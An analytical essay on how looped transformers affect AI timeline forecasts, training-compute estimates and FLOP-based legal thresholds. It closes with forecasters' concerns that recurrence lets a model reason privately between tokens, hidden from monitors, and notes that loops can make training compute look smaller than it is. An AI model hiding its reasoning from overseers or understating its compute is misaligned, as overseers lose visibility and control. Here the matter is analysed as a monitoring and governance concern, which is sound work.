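The recent expansion of reinforcement learning also broke a trend. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that two years of doubling every 3.5 months made AI models' time horizons about ten times as long as they would otherwise have been, which equals about two years of progress at the earlier pace. The post also notes that compute costs grew no faster than before. A break like this can change a forecast a lot, because it shows that progress depends less on compute than the forecaster assumed.

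Loops would count as a break in the trend if they gave an equal-compute advantage of more than about 3× at frontier budgets, which is the software progress expected in a full year. A smaller advantage would also count if it kept growing over several tenfold increases in compute. Under Vegesna and Dahal's exponents, loops would raise software progress from 3× to only about 3.25× a year, a change no forecaster could detect within an interval that runs from 2× to 50×.

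Capability scores of released models are unlikely to reveal a break either, because individual models can stray from the trend for many other reasons. Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. If g is 15, a multiplier of 1.6 would add 2.4 points and a multiplier of 3.1 would add 5.8. The evidence would have to come from pairs of models that differ only in their loops, with both models in each pair trained on the same data and with the same amount of compute. The comparison would need to be repeated at several compute budgets.

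### The biological anchors with fewer parameters

Unlike most forecasts, Cotra's biological anchors give a date that depends on the number of parameters, because Cotra used that number to estimate the training data. A looped model can use the same FLOPs per pass with fewer parameters, which seems to reduce the data it needs.

A model that runs its whole stack four times stores a quarter of the parameters of an ordinary model with the same FLOPs per pass. If the data requirement grows as the 0.8 power of the parameter count, the looped model needs less data by a factor of 4^0.8, or about three. Training compute is FLOPs per pass times the number of passes, so it also falls threefold. With g at 15, transformative AI would arrive 4.9 months earlier. The exponent of 0.8 is only illustrative. Hoffmann and colleagues' finding that parameters and data should grow together implies a value near 1,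 which would make the reduction fourfold and the shift 6.1 months.

This calculation removes three-quarters of the parameters but wrongly assumes that the model stays equally capable. Schwethelm and colleagues measured an exponent φ of 0.46, which means that a block run four times counts as only 1.9 blocks. The looped model therefore performs like an ordinary one with 47% (1.9/4) of the original parameters. It may need less data, but only in the way that any smaller, less capable model does.

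To regain the lost capability, the developer has to widen the looped model until its effective parameter count is back to the original. Each pass then takes 4/1.9, or about 2.1, times the FLOPs of the ordinary model. According to the fitted law, the two models need the same data to reach the same loss, so training compute rises 2.1-fold instead of falling threefold, and the milestone comes 3.3 months later.

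Loops would reduce the requirement only if φ were above 1. The value of 0.46 describes text prediction, while Cotra was interested in the ability to do useful work, so it may not rule out the threefold saving. Schwethelm and colleagues found higher values on some tasks and couldn't measure φ for mathematical reasoning. Their highest value was 0.94, for reading comprehension in models with hyperconnections. Even this would raise the training compute of the fully looped model by about 9%, and the ordinary models in that comparison didn't have hyperconnections.

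### Estimating the compute of a looped model

Outsiders often have to estimate training compute as 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, because developers are more likely to disclose these than chips and running time. If N counts only unique parameters, the formula leaves out the compute used in repeated passes. In Schwethelm and colleagues' designs, actual compute is 1.7 times the estimate for two loops, 2.5 times for four and 3.5 times for eight. For Ouro-2.6B, 6ND gives 1.2 × 10²³ FLOPs, while counting every loop gives about 5 × 10²³.

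Knowing the number of loops isn't always enough to correct the estimate. If the backward pass covers only the last b of r loops, the compute is

C ≈ [6N_once + (2(r − b) + 6b)·N_rec]·D

An outsider therefore also needs to know b and how the parameters are divided between the shared block and the single-use layers. For models such as Huginn, where r varied during training, the outsider needs the average r too. Estimates based on chips and running time don't require any of these details, but the analyst has to know how much of the chips' capacity the developer used.

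Undercounting training compute would distort the trends forecasters rely on. Suppose that frontier developers switched to four loops over three years and analysts kept using 6ND. By the end, their compute estimates would be too low by a factor of 2.5, with the error growing by about 1.36× a year. The models would perform just as well, so analysts would conclude that algorithms had improved by 4.1× a year instead of 3×.

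The mistake would cancel out if forecasters also used the underestimated growth in compute, but not if they took the growth in compute from chip sales or data centres and multiplied it by the inflated rate of algorithmic progress. With compute growing at 5× a year, g would rise from 15 to about 20. The forecast would then place a milestone that needs 1,000 times today's effective compute three months too early, even though loops had saved no compute.

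Statistical estimates based on parameters and data have a similar weakness. Ho and colleagues' formula treats algorithmic progress as growth in what each parameter and token can do. It would record a 1.4× improvement in the use of parameters for a model with four plain loops, even though that model needs 1.7× the compute of an equally good ordinary model.

Loops also make parameter counts a poorer guide to capability. Under the formula with a ceiling in *Truncate or Not?*, a fully looped model could perform like an ordinary model with one to three times its parameters, depending on the number of loops. But parameter counts were already a rough guide, because mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token and developers train small models on very different amounts of text.

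### Legal thresholds set in FLOPs

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) gives the EU AI Act's threshold for systemic risk as 10²⁵ FLOPs. Each reuse of a layer takes additional operations, so a full count of training compute includes every loop, but that count is hard for outsiders to check.

Take a model with 60 billion unique parameters, half of them in a block that runs four times, and train it on 15 trillion tokens:

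| Method of counting | Training compute (FLOPs) | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|
| 6ND with unique parameters | 5.4 × 10²⁴ | No |
| All loops, backward pass through the last two | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | No, by 1% |
| All loops, backward pass through all four | 1.35 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

A regulator who knew only the model's parameter and token counts would place it well below the threshold in every case. To classify it correctly, the regulator would need the number of forward and backward loops, or records from the chips.

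The error matters most for models near the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training run, the largest it knew of, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, or 50 times the threshold. An estimate 2.5 times too low would still put such a model far above the threshold. Smaller models with downloadable weights are more likely to fall near it. Outsiders can inspect those models to see which layers repeat, but not how far the backward pass went.

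Loops also change how capable a model is at the threshold. An ordinary model would need 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOPs to match a looped model trained with 10²⁵ FLOPs and a multiplier of 1.6. But algorithmic progress of 3× a year has the same effect every five months, so regulators have to revise compute thresholds with or without loops. With four plain loops, however, a model at the threshold performs only as well as an ordinary one trained with 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOPs.

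A developer might also train a model with few loops and run it with more, adding compute that a training threshold doesn't cover. Greenblatt's concern about an adjustable "dial" in Astra would apply here. The evidence so far suggests that adding loops after training has limited benefit. Schwethelm and colleagues point out that in the law fitted by Prairie and colleagues, the benefit of extra loops levels off at about the average number used in training.

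### Limited data and memory

Loops might affect forecasts more if text or memory ran out before compute did. But a shortage of text alone isn't a reason to share weights, unless the developer has to repeat the text so often that a larger model would memorise it. Suppose a developer has ten times the compute but no new text. With Schwethelm and colleagues' constants for ordinary models, making the model ten times larger removes 44% of the loss that comes from having too few parameters. Running the same model in ten loops is equivalent to having about 2.9 times as many parameters, and removes 23%.

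Developers can also add depth without sharing weights. Vegesna and Dahal report that, when trained on a billion tokens at a fixed width, their language models kept improving up to 128 layers. This is encouraging for developers with more compute than text, but a billion tokens is tiny by current standards.

Lifland's forecast is later than that of the AI Futures Project's model, partly because data is scarce. If loops let language models learn much more from the same text, he would have a reason to move his forecast closer to the model's. The results from language models trained on 100 million words aren't strong enough to justify that change.

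The effect on memory is similar. Schwethelm and colleagues calculate that, at equal depth and a width of about 2,200, eight loops reduce the memory for weights from 2.55 to 0.98 gigabytes. An 80-gigabyte chip can then handle 108 conversations of 4,000 tokens at once, compared with 105 for the ordinary model. The gain is small because the KV cache, which loops don't shrink, takes up most of the memory. Loops would reduce demand for memory more in large models that serve few users at a time, where the weights take up a larger share.

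If developers use loops to make existing models deeper, demand for arithmetic rises instead. Suppose a company uses half of its chips to serve customers and loops raise the arithmetic per answer by 13%, as in the earlier estimate for GLM-5.4. Producing the same number of answers would take 56.5% of the chips and leave 13% less compute for training and experiments. With g at 15, this would delay the next milestone by about half a month, unless the company raised its prices or bought more chips.

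### What forecasters have said about recurrence

Forecasters have said more about how recurrence could hide a model's reasoning than about how much compute it could save. In the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, written before the reports about Astra, the AI Futures Project's forecasters explain why their personal views differ from their forecasting model. They mention scarce data, AI systems' research judgement, spending on data centres and unknown errors in the forecasting model, but not architecture.

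The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, includes recurrence among the breakthroughs of March 2027. The model it describes passes vectors from its late layers back to its early layers as it moves from one token to the next, which would let it build up a long train of thought without writing anything down. A recursive transformer instead repeats layers while processing each token, so its hidden reasoning can run only as long as its loops allow. Reports that Astra uses loops therefore don't show that the scenario's breakthrough has arrived early.

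Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, replied publicly to Pachocki's statement about Astra's depth. Kahn quotes the reply, which begins "even if OpenAI doesn't go further", after describing experts' fears that other companies will copy and extend the method. These concerns are about monitoring and don't imply an earlier date for any milestone.

*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* discusses Fabien Roger's forecasting question of whether early transformative AI would reason mainly in text. Roger's definition allows up to 100,000 sequential operations between pieces of readable text. A forward pass of GPT-3 takes about 400, so a model of that depth could loop 250 times and still qualify. The post also quotes Geoffrey Irving's objection that a limit has to be very low to constrain what a model can work out in private. No released looped model comes close to exceeding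 Roger's limit, but even ordinary models may already do too much between tokens to meet Irving's standard.

The post's author expects the number of loops to stay fairly small, because large looped models have used fewer loops than Huginn did. But he considers this a key uncertainty. If hundreds of loops per token turn out to be practical, he says, Astra has probably started a race towards more recurrent models.
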